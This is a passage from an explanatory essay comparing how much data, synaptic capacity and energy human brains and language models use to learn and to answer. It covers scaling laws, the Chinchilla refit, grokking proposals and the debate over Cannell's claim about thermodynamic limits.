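The senses may still matter. A blind child can hold a cup while somebody says "cup", and even a little experience like this could save a learner a lot of reading. *Brain Efficiency* suggests that language models need so many words because they have to learn what words mean without first having a model of the physical world. If so, adding pictures should reduce how much text they need, but results so far are disappointing. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, no entry in the track with images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. Gwern adds that training on several kinds of data has not greatly changed how quickly models improve as they get more data. Researchers may not have found the right way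 to combine different kinds of data yet.

### Choosing what to learn

Children can ask questions and decide what to look at, while a language model usually has to learn from whatever text its developers provide. In theory, a learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a learner must find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a substance melts. Testing random temperatures takes about 100 trials to narrow the answer to roughly 1 degree. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only seven, because each trial halves the range. The advantage grows as more precision is needed.

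Gwern doubts that children explore this efficiently. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often seem to press things at random in a new game. Research on language models has found that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new text. The benefit declines after that, so it is hard to see a child's hundredth viewing of a video as optimal.

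Parents do some of the choosing, however, by naming the object a child is looking at and responding to mistakes. The third BabyLM competition added a track in which a model could get feedback from a larger, fully trained one, and the track's best entry learned from this feedback by trial and error. Charpentier reports that the track's leading entries beat the best methods from earlier years, but the larger model had learned from far more than 100 million words.

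Better selection of training text could also help models a good deal. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, mixing rare facts with junk reduced what a model stored by a factor of 20. *Brain Efficiency* proposes using a small network to pick the passages a larger one would learn most from. A 20-fold gain would be large, but the gap between the number of words people and models learn from is 10,000 times larger.

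### Learning through a body

A related idea is that intelligence needs a body, because moving around and handling things teaches cause and effect in a way that reading can't. If this were the main explanation, data from robots should have made models much better at other tasks. Gwern says it hasn't. Gato, a DeepMind model from 2022 that learned to chat, play games and control a robot arm, showed no such benefit. The benefit has mostly gone the other way, since robots become more capable when their developers start from a model trained on text and images.

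Evidence from people also counts against a strong version of this idea. Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk, but usually have normal intelligence. The chick experiment supports a weaker version. The networks received images in the order a moving animal would see them, and learned from that order which views belonged to the same object. A body may therefore help mainly by producing well-organised data, which a network can use without having a body.

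### What a genome can hold

Children might also need less data because evolution has already done part of the learning. The human genome limits how much they could inherit. It has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that this is far too little to replace a language model's training, especially since the same genome has to describe the rest of the body. The genome also couldn't contain the vocabulary of any particular language, because a child learns whichever language the people around it speak.

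The genome's limit of 750 megabytes rules out inheriting an encyclopedia's worth of facts, but useful inborn knowledge could take up very little space. The 12.5 million bits of English that an adult has learned would fill only 0.2 per cent of the genome, and grammar accounts for about 700 of those bits. The genome could easily hold some general expectations about how languages work. It could also hold a better way of learning, since the program that defines and trains a network like GPT-2 fits into a few hundred lines of code, and an improved version wouldn't need much space either.

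In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with ladders, spikes and a key. Most finished it in about two minutes. When the researchers replaced the familiar objects with meaningless patterns and removed other clues, people took more than 20 minutes, although the rules were the same. A program that learned the game from scratch did about equally well on both versions. People's speed depended heavily on what they already knew. The experiment can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned growing up, although they must have learned about specific objects such as ladders.

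Gwern doubts that the brain has a much better learning method. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that neurons could plausibly follow, but none has outperformed backpropagation. The human brain looks like a larger version of other primates' brains, with no obvious new mechanism. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, was still hard to beat years after its invention in 2017.

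These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but researchers haven't searched very hard for methods that need little data. *Brain Efficiency* notes that developers with huge collections of text had little reason to. When Q Labs ran a contest that limited only the data, entrants cut their models' uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of 30 equally likely options to 20 in eight weeks. The brain's size may also help it learn from less data, since larger networks tend to learn more from each example and the brain has thousands of times as many connections as the networks in these experiments.

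## Why the brain may have more synapses than its knowledge needs

Even on the highest estimate of what a person knows, the brain has 100 synapses per bit of stored information. On Landauer's estimate, it has 100,000. A well-trained language model needs only half a parameter per bit. The extra synapses might be waste, or the brain might need them because of how neurons work. They might also help people learn from little data.

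### Evolution and learning rules

The brain may be wasteful at language and science because evolution has had little time to adapt it to them. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that humans have evolved very little since science began, so the brain probably isn't optimally designed for it. Language is older than science but far younger than vision.

If this were the main explanation, the brain should have fewer surplus synapses for vision than for language. But Beren Millidge estimated that the gap between brain and model is at least as large for vision as for language, although image models don't do everything the visual cortex does.

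Useless synapses would also waste energy. Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and more in young children. Someone who needed less energy would be more likely to survive a famine. Shulman estimated that doubling the brain's size would raise cognitive ability by about two standard deviations, which would take an average person into the top 2 or 3 per cent. But the brain would then need 40 per cent of the body's present energy supply. He concluded that the benefits and drawbacks of more intelligence have been closely balanced. Evolution should therefore have favoured anyone who could think equally well with fewer synapses.

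Evolution doesn't always find the best design, though. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that ravens and parrots behave almost as intelligently as chimpanzees with much smaller brains, so a more compact design than the primate brain is possible. Surgeons also sometimes remove or disconnect half of a young child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and at that age the remaining half can take over many of the lost functions. This suggests the brain may have about twice as many synapses as it needs, but the surplus to explain is at least 50 times larger than that.

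A poor learning rule could waste synapses too. If each synapse adjusts using only the signals that reach it, many might store the same information. No known rule of this kind beats backpropagation, but the brain may use one that nobody has thought of yet. People also learn a new fact from far fewer repetitions than a language model needs, which would be surprising if the brain's learning rule were poor. The brain may learn this quickly by changing many synapses at once, which would make its storage less dense but wouldn't be a flaw.

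### Copies and noise

An ordinary computer has separate memory and processor, so a program can store a number once and use it a million times. A synapse does both jobs, because its strength stores information and sets the effect of each signal that crosses it. Byrnes suggests that if 1,000 different calculations depend on one bit of knowledge, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. This alone would account for his original figure of 0.001 bits per synapse.

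Vision is the clearest example. A convolutional network slides one detector across a whole picture. A detector covering three by three pixels has nine parameters, and applying it to a picture of a million pixels takes about nine million multiplications. Byrnes thinks the visual cortex instead consists of hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which has to learn about edges separately. If 200,000 patches each learned the same nine parameters, storing them would take 1.8 million synapses.

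However, the visual cortex makes up only 18 per cent of the cortex. Even if all its synapses were redundant copies and the rest of the cortex held all the knowledge, leaving it out would raise the stored information per synapse by only about a fifth. Byrnes admits he has no equally neat explanation for most other areas. Language may need fewer copies than vision, because words arrive one after another and the same synapses can process each in turn.

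The brain may also need copies because neurons are unreliable. Bartol and colleagues considered a synapse that responds to only one signal in ten. If 44 such synapses carried the same signal and failed independently, the chance of missing it would fall to 1 per cent. Unreliability could therefore explain why the brain uses tens of synapses for one connection, but probably not thousands. A chip doesn't need these copies, because its arithmetic is far more reliable. Copies also protect the brain's knowledge when neurons die.

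Byrnes has guessed at how several such factors might combine. Ten neighbouring synapses on the same branch of a neuron might act as one connection, and ten neighbouring groups of neurons might each have their own version of it. Each effective connection would then use 100 synapses, giving the brain a trillion of them. If people know a trillion bits, his revised ceiling, each effective connection would store 1 bit, close to a language model's 2 bits per parameter. On Landauer's estimate, each would store only 0.001 bits. Physical limits could explain most of the surplus if people know as much as Byrnes's ceiling allows, but not if they know as little as Landauer thought. Byrnes says he is hazy on the details, and nobody has measured how many synapses the brain uses for one connection.

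### Compact circuits and cheap circuits

Cannell argues that a circuit that needs few operations to run is never also compact. His example is storing a three-dimensional scene on a computer. A small neural network can store the scene in little memory, but working out what is at a single point uses all of the network's parameters. With a million parameters, this takes about two million operations. A tree-shaped index of a million points takes up much more memory, but finding any point takes about 20 steps, because each step halves the number of points left. Cannell thinks that a language model is like the compact network, and that the brain's language areas are a larger version of the same circuit, with only a few connections active at a time.

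Byrnes replies that the brain doesn't seem to do more thinking per operation than GPT-3, but his estimate is too uncertain to settle the argument.

The mixture-of-experts models that Allen-Zhu and Li tested are better evidence on whether circuits that need little computation have to be large. One of these models used about 11 times less computation per token than an ordinary model of the same size, yet stored nearly as much knowledge per parameter. Cannell could still be right about the brain, since a network that uses a far smaller share of its connections at a time might lose more storage capacity. But the brain stores at least 200 times less per connection than a well-trained model, so the loss would have to be much larger than in this experiment.

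Cannell also thinks that the brain is large because it can get more synapses more easily than more experience. He estimates that the language areas perform 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 30 years, compared with 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train GPT-3. He explains the difference by saying that the brain is equivalent to a much larger model trained on much less data. He argues that performance depends mostly on the total computation used in training, and less on how a learner divides it between size and data.

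### Whether size can replace data

A formula for how language models improve can test this argument. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They found that a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the amount of text. Their formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained using these results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that some of the published numbers in it were wrong, because the program that fitted them had stopped too early and because of rounding. They reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

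L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the loss in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because a writer's next word is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens grows.

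A model with 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would need about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> training tokens at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Someone who took in five tokens a second, day and night, would need 13 million years to reach that total. Using the Chinchilla formula instead of the ratio gives about 8 million years.

Shulman made this point on the podcast, saying that a human-sized brain would ideally get "many millions of years of education". People can't have this because they die of other causes first. If 2 per cent of people died each year, 67 per cent would survive a childhood of 20 years, 13 per cent would survive one of 100 years and fewer than two in a billion would survive one of 1,000. The chance of surviving childhood therefore falls exponentially as childhood gets longer, while a company that trains a model for twice as long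 pays only about twice as much. Shulman concludes that animals get far too little training for the size of their brains.

His argument could explain why people fill so little of their storage capacity, but not why they evolved so much of it. The formula can show how much a learner gains from extra parameters when text is limited. The next table uses a billion tokens, or 750 million words, which is more than seven times what a 13-year-old has encountered. The last row shows a smaller model that uses the same total computation as the 100-trillion-parameter model.

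| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 0.357 | 1.064 | 3.24 | 25 |
| 175 billion | 1 billion | 0.059 | 1.064 | 2.94 | 19 |
| 100 trillion | 1 billion | 0.007 | 1.064 | 2.89 | 18 |
| 175 billion | 570 billion | 0.059 | 0.104 | 1.98 | 7 |

With 100 trillion parameters, the data term is about 160 times the size term. A model the size of GPT-3 could match this model with only 15 per cent more text. Under this formula, size alone can't make a learner as sample-efficient as a person. Cannell's claim about total computation also fails under the formula, because the models in the last two rows use equal amounts of computation and the smaller one does far better.

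If brains followed the same formula, a brain could lose more than 99 per cent of its synapses and predict almost as well. Natural selection would then have strongly favoured brains with fewer synapses. So either the formula doesn't apply to brains, or the extra synapses do something other than store knowledge.

*Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big*, a reply to Cannell, expresses doubt that anyone can convert brain size and lifetime experience into parameters and tokens to within a factor of ten. Errors of that size would not change the calculation's conclusion. With a tenth as many parameters and ten times as much text, the data term would still be about 30 times the size term.

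A more serious problem is that brains may learn differently from transformers. Byrnes thinks their learning algorithms are so unlike a transformer's that he wouldn't expect the formula to apply even approximately. He also thinks the brain has far less memory capacity than Shulman's argument requires. With a trillion effective connections, the ideal education would take about 130,000 years, which is still impossible but a hundred times shorter. People also often stop improving at a skill after long practice, whereas a severely undertrained network should keep getting better.

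The formula may not hold for language models this large. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had a loss up to 70 per cent higher than others that used similar amounts of computation. The model with 100 trillion parameters would have only 0.00001 tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the formula also works less well for small models trained on very large amounts of text.

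Another weakness is that the formula gives extra parameters the same benefit however much text there is. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that links the effects of size and data. On one large set of training runs, its errors in predicting models larger than those used for fitting were about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. Such a law could give a different value for extra size when text is scarce, but these training runs can't show how a network as large as the brain would behave.

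The closest test so far is the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose largest network had 140 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens. With strong weight decay, their results fitted this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N<sup>1.02</sup>

The model with 1.4 billion parameters was therefore already within 0.04 nats of the predicted limit, and making it larger would hardly help. But averaging many networks of 300 million parameters lowered the limit to 3.27, with each network trained for longer and with less weight decay than was best for a single network. So the limit depends on the training method, and a better method might make extra size more valuable.

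### Keeping unlikely ideas

In June 2024, Byrnes suggested that extra capacity might help a learner by letting it track many hypotheses at once. He pictures the brain as acting on a small set of beliefs while also holding a vast number of other hypotheses, nearly all of them false, and keeping track of how likely each one is in case the evidence for it builds up.

A child who hears "dog" as a brown dog runs past might think the word means the animal, the colour or the running. A learner that remembers only its favourite guess has to start again if that guess is wrong. One that keeps track of all three can still use what it has already heard, so it needs fewer examples but more storage. If it tracked 1,000 rival hypotheses for every belief, 99.9 per cent of its records would concern ideas it never ends up using. Its storage would then look extremely inefficient when measured by what it knows.

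Byrnes had earlier found it implausible that this sort of reason could explain the brain having 1,000 times more capacity than it needed. He argued that if a network can shrink by 99.9 per cent without losing anything important, there is probably a way to do the learning in the smaller form too. This objection is good for AI, since programmers can choose how to represent information, but weaker for the brain, which has to work with neurons and may have no way to learn in such a compact form.

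Distillation offers some support for the idea. In distillation, a developer trains a large model and then trains a small one to imitate its predictions. This usually gives a better small model than training on the original data alone. Byrnes thinks the large model needs its extra capacity to keep track of unlikely hypotheses, and that the small one can copy only the useful beliefs.

Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble into a network one-eighth its size, and that network did better than the limit they had predicted for one ordinary network of any size. But they also trained a network to imitate another of the same size, and the copy did better than the original. Some of the benefit of distillation must therefore come from the extra training, not from the teacher's size.

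Children's brains seem to follow a similar pattern, since people have the most synapses in childhood and lose many as they grow up. However, adults still have about 100 trillion. If the brain needed its surplus only for early learning, one would expect it to remove far more synapses afterwards. Adults keep learning, so they may still need some spare capacity, but probably less than a small child does.

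### Training huge networks differently

Gwern proposes that a huge network could learn much more from each example if developers trained it differently. The idea builds on grokking, which researchers discovered in small networks learning simple arithmetic. At first the network memorises its training examples and gets nearly all new problems wrong. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to solve new problems because it has replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Weight decay makes this more likely because it penalises large parameters, which memorising many separate answers tends to require.

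Gwern thinks ordinary language models stop at something like the first stage. They quickly find a solution that combines memorised text with useful shortcuts, and training then refines that solution. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, a process Gwern calls catapulting, could move the network to better solutions. The network would have to be enormous, because extra parameters create more routes between solutions.

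The proposed model would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion. Gwern reaches the higher figure by noting that networks that grok are usually several orders of magnitude larger than their task seems to require, and that the best models of the time had roughly a trillion parameters. The proposed model would learn from about 100 million words of varied text, the same amount as the main BabyLM track. It would probably do badly on ordinary tests until late in training, and would remember few facts even then. Developers could then shrink it to a practical size and teach it more facts.

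This would explain why people understand a lot but remember little. Gwern thinks savants fit the pattern too. Kim Peek memorised thousands of books but couldn't explain many common proverbs, as if his brain had stopped at memorising. But savants are rare and often have brain injuries, so they are weak evidence about how ordinary brains learn. Gwern also acknowledges that research on spaced repetition, in which people review facts at increasing intervals, seems to show that remembering more helps understanding. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorising gets in the way of learning general methods.

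There is almost no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate in large models. Mandal and colleagues used such cycles successfully in *q0*, but on networks of 1.8 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times smaller than Gwern's minimum. The gains came partly from combining many copies of a network, so the experiment doesn't show what the cycles would achieve in one very large network.

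A full test would be difficult but not impossible. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters for one pass through a billion tokens would take 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about twice the computation used to train GPT-3. But grokking takes many passes, and the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each.

Gwern suggests starting with small models and arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and use only those to compare catapulting with ordinary training. If the catapulted models improved faster on them as training continued, even while doing worse on easy problems, the method would be worth trying on larger networks. Researchers could also inspect the models to see whether they had learned a real method for arithmetic.

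## How much energy brains and models use

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2025, a chatbot's typical answer took about as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds, probably less than a person needs to write the same answer. But training a large model can take as much energy as a brain would use in 30,000 years, although millions of people then use the model.

### Energy per answer

Google made the most thorough measurement by monitoring the machines that run its Gemini chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06, idle machines held ready for surges in demand used 0.02, and cooling and power conversion used another 0.02. The total excludes training,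 the outside networks that carry the prompt, and the user's own device.

Elsworth and colleagues also list earlier figures for other chatbots, including estimates by the research institute Epoch AI and the researcher Alex de Vries, and a number that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published without explaining what it covered. *How much energy does AI really use* (Peters, 2025) mentions a much higher outside estimate for GPT-5.

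| Chatbot | Watt-hours per prompt | Equivalent brain time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, AI chips only | 0.10 | 18 seconds | Measured in Google's most efficient data centres |
| Gemini, full count | 0.24 | 43 seconds | Measured across all its data centres |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 54 seconds | Epoch AI's estimate |
| ChatGPT | 0.34 | 1 minute | Altman's figure, method unknown |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 9 minutes | De Vries's estimate |
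| GPT-5 | up to 40 | 2 hours | Outside estimate |

Such figures go out of date quickly. The energy Gemini uses per prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly because Google improved its models. Models may have become more efficient since then, but many also write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

A median is a poor guide to how much energy demanding tasks use. SiliconANGLE's *AI’s power drain* (2025) notes that Gemini uses considerably more energy when it generates images or analyses a lot of data. Google also calculated each model's average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so the figure doesn't show how much energy use varies between individual prompts.

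The energy a model uses on longer tasks can be estimated roughly from its energy per token. The French company Mistral AI treats 400 tokens as a typical chatbot response. If Gemini's median response is about that long, each token takes 2.2 joules. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning would then use 6 watt-hours, as much energy as a brain uses in 18 minutes. An agent, a model that works through a long task alone, might write a million tokens. That would take 600 watt-hours, so the agent would use less energy than a brain only if the task took a person more than 30 hours. A larger model would need more energy per token, and rereading long documents would add to the total.

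### Energy per word

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy people and language models use per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. For the models, the paper uses benchmark measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips and assumes that a word is two tokens. The models used clearly less energy per word than people.

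Two weaknesses in this method nearly cancel out. Using the English average of about 1.3 tokens per word would reduce the estimate of the models' energy by a third. But the benchmark counts only the energy used by the main chips, and Elsworth and colleagues found that running Gemini took 1.72 times as much energy as its main chips alone. Correcting for both raises the models' estimated energy per word by about 15 per cent.

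The result depends much more on how much of the brain one counts. Olin-Ammentorp includes all 20 watts, because a person who is talking can't switch off sight or hearing to save energy. This makes sense for comparing a person with a machine that could do the same job, but counting only the areas involved is a fairer way to judge how efficiently the brain handles language. If language and general knowledge take up a tenth of the brain and a tenth of its energy, the brain needs 0.6 joules per word. Gemini needs 2.9 joules per word if its responses average 400 tokens. The whole brain would therefore use twice as much energy per word as Gemini, while the areas for language and general knowledge would use a fifth as much.

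The models also benefit from batching, which means processing many people's requests at the same time. Before a chip can use a model's parameters, it has to load them from memory, and one load can serve a whole batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

E = m + k/b

Here k is the energy needed to load the parameters, b is the number of requests in the batch and m is the additional energy each request needs. The requests in a batch share k equally, so with 100 users, each accounts for a hundredth of it. Very large batches save little more energy and make everyone wait longer. A brain serves only one person, so it has to be efficient without batching.

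### Energy for learning

Over 20 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and Nvidia's H100 chips perform very roughly half a trillion useful FLOP per joule in large runs. The last three rows of this table are estimates based on those two figures.

| Learner | Energy (kilowatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Brain, 13 years | 2,300 |
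| Brain, 20 years | 3,500 |
| Whole body, 20 years at 100 watts | 17,500 |
| NanoGPT Slowrun record of April 2026, 75 million words | 1,500 |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 6,700 |
| 10 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 670,000 |
| 50 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 6 million |

Training the last model would use as much energy as 1,700 brains do in 20 years. This is in line with Olin-Ammentorp's statement that training can take millions of kilowatt-hours, and the largest commercial models may need many times more.

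Most of the difference comes from the amount of text. The Slowrun record used only about as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. At 700 watts for each of its 32 chips, the 68-hour run used about a third less energy than a child's brain uses in 13 years, though the child also learns to walk, draw and recognise faces in that time. The model trained on 36 trillion tokens used thousands of times more energy than either.

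Olin-Ammentorp calculates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years, which is 22,000 kilowatt-hours at 100 watts. But the energy also depends on the number of training tokens. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter takes less than a third of Olin-Ammentorp's figure, and training it on 2,000 tokens per parameter takes 30 times that figure.

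One training run can serve a huge number of users, which spreads its energy use over many prompts. If the model in the last row answered a billion prompts a day for a year, training would add 0.016 watt-hours to each prompt, or 7 per cent of the energy Gemini uses to answer one. If training took 100 times as much energy, it would add 1.6 watt-hours to each prompt, several times what Gemini uses to answer one.

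A person's learning can't be copied, so the energy it took has to be spread over one career. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours. Spreading the energy the brain uses in its first 20 years over those hours adds 44 watt-hours to the 20 it uses in each hour of work. Counting the whole body raises the total from 64 to about 320 watt-hours. On that basis, the energy for one Gemini prompt would power less than three seconds of a person's work. Including heating, transport and food production would make people look even less efficient, but a fair comparison would then also have to include making the chips and building the data centres.

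Altman made a similar argument on 20 February 2026, at an Indian Express event in New Delhi. When asked about the energy needed to train AI models, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). He counted about 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. Gizmodo quotes him as adding the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. 3DTested's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* reports that he also thinks AI "has already caught up" with people in the energy each needs to answer a question after training.

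Altman is right that a fair comparison has to include learning on both sides. But 20 years of food supplies about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, and the large training run in the table takes more than 300 times as much, so his argument works only if that energy is shared among many users. Adding the energy that earlier generations used during human evolution doesn't help, because language models learn from text those generations wrote, so the same energy would count toward the model too. His claim about energy per question is plausible for short answers, but it would be wrong for GPT-5 if the estimate of 40 watt-hours is anywhere near correct.

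### Why the brain needs so little power

A chip keeps most of a model's parameters some distance from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Olin-Ammentorp gives the example of the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes in its largest cache, the fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so the chip has to read nearly all of it from main memory for every token. At the H100's top speed of 3.3 terabytes per second, this takes 3 milliseconds, and with only one user the arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time.

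Moving the parameters also takes energy. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that sending one bit one nanometre along a wire takes about 10<sup>-19</sup> joules, and that the main memory is about 3 centimetres away. At that rate, loading 50 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 2.4 joules. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.2 joules, so without batching the chip would use 12 times as much energy on moving parameters as on arithmetic. With a batch of 100, moving them takes only 0.024 joules per user.

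Synapses both store the brain's equivalent of a model's parameters and do the processing, so the brain never has to move those parameters. It only has to send signals between neurons, and it has far fewer neurons than synapses. Cannell estimates that a computer with separate memory would need 300 kilowatts just to read out a brain-sized network 100 times a second.

The brain also sends few signals. Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of 0.7 signals per second for each neuron. A neuron with 6,000 synapses therefore receives about 4,200 signals a second but sends only one every 1.4 seconds. A quiet synapse uses little energy, although the brain still has to grow and maintain it. This may help explain why the brain can have so many synapses for so little knowledge. A chip has to load every parameter it uses, whereas a brain uses energy mainly for the few signals that cross its network.

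The brain also saves energy by running slowly. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip runs about a billion cycles a second. Cannell calculates that an artificial brain using 10 watts at the speed of neurons would need 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times faster. Neurons also work at a lower voltage, about 0.07 volts compared with about 1 volt for chips. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so charging the same wire to 1 volt takes about 200 times as much energy as charging it to 0.07 volts.

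Despite these advantages, chips have nearly matched the brain's energy use per operation. If each signal crossing a synapse counts as one operation, Olin-Ammentorp's figures give the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, depending on whether it has 100 trillion or 1,000 trillion synapses. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he cites fall below this range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach the bottom of it. With 100 trillion synapses and Byrnes's preferred rate of 0.1 signals per second, the brain would perform only 0.5 trillion operations per joule, and chips would already be more efficient. But if each signal is equivalent to 100 operations, the brain is still much more efficient.

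### How close the brain is to physical limits

In 2022, Cannell argued that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the physical minimum for a computer of its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the gap at about a factor of a million. If Cannell is right, AI hardware that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left to improve.

Cannell starts from a limit discovered by the physicist Rolf Landauer, who is not the psychologist behind the memory estimates. Erasing one bit must release at least this much energy as heat:

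E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, the minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts, or 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. Cannell argues that a real computer needs more, because a bit with so little energy is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate falls to 1 per cent, and at 1 electronvolt errors are extremely rare.

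Cannell then treats a wire as a row of segments about 1 nanometre long, each of which must use this energy to pass on a bit. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring. If each part carries 10 bits per second, reliable signalling takes at least 1 watt. He estimates another 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, assuming each signal is equivalent to multiplying two numbers with 8-bit precision. The minimum is therefore 1 or 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

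Critics disputed nearly every step of Cannell's argument. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* points out that a computer could in principle recover most of the energy in a bit when it erases it, however reliable the bit is. It would then lose only the Landauer limit of 0.02 electronvolts, a fiftieth of Cannell's figure for reliable bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method requires about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

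Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and that nobody knows how to build a practical computer that does. He agreed that he should have made the restriction to conventional computers clear more consistently. So his claim is about what engineers can build in the near future, and the laws of physics don't guarantee that it will stay true.

The model of the wire has a more basic problem, which would affect conventional computers too. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, an account of a contest to check Cannell's claims, includes Byrnes's objection to the model. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal travels so fast that the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. The segments never hold different bits, so no segment has to erase its old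 bit and copy its neighbour's, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply to each segment.

Another contestant, spxtr, tested the model on a 100-metre coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz loses 0.906 watts along the cable. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so each bit loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10<sup>-15</sup> joules). Cannell's minimum was about 10 femtojoules per millimetre, nearly 200 times as much. Cannell responded that his model gives the right answer for real cables if thicker wires have longer segments. But if segment length depends on the wire, the model no longer sets one minimum for all wires.

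The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's views, became much more sceptical and called the wire model "likely invalid". Physicists who spoke to Open Philanthropy for Carlsmith's report also give little support to a strict version of the claim. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), says the brain's huge energy needs suggest that evolution has made it highly efficient. This is compatible with Riedel's view, because evolution can only improve on what cells can do.

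The brain is therefore probably far from the limits of physics, but a weaker version of Cannell's practical point still holds. Wires on real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, as his model predicts, even if spxtr is right that engineering constraints are the cause. Chips that store parameters where they use them could save a lot of energy without any new physics.

### When energy matters

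Byrnes thinks Cannell is wrong about wires, but says in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he was reluctant to spend time on the argument because it doesn't directly affect the risks from AI. In a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he imagines an AI that does a person's work but uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, those 20 kilowatts would cost 2 dollars an hour. The minimum wage in Massachusetts, where he lived, was 14.25 dollars an hour. A data centre had given one reader a price of 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, including cooling and security, and even at that price the AI would cost 8 dollars an hour.

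The argument has a limit, which Byrnes missed in an earlier version. At 10,000 times the brain's power, the AI would need 200 kilowatts, and electricity alone would cost about 20 dollars an hour, which is more than the minimum wage but less than many skilled workers earn. The 6 million kilowatt-hours for training in the table would cost about 600,000 dollars, a small expense for a company with billions in revenue.

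Energy becomes a constraint when AI has to carry its own power supply. A 1-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 20-watt brain for 50 hours but a 20-kilowatt computer for only three minutes, and a robot would also need power to move. The robot could send its data to a distant computer instead, but it would depend on a fast and reliable connection.

Energy would also limit the number of AI workers. The world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough to run at most 250 million AI workers at 20 kilowatts each. Cannell expects a brain-sized AI to need only about 1 kilowatt if 1,000 copies share the same chips, which would raise the maximum to 5 billion. Byrnes thinks chips would run out long before electricity, because making more chips is much harder than making the solar cells to power them.

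## Where explicit programs beat learned networks

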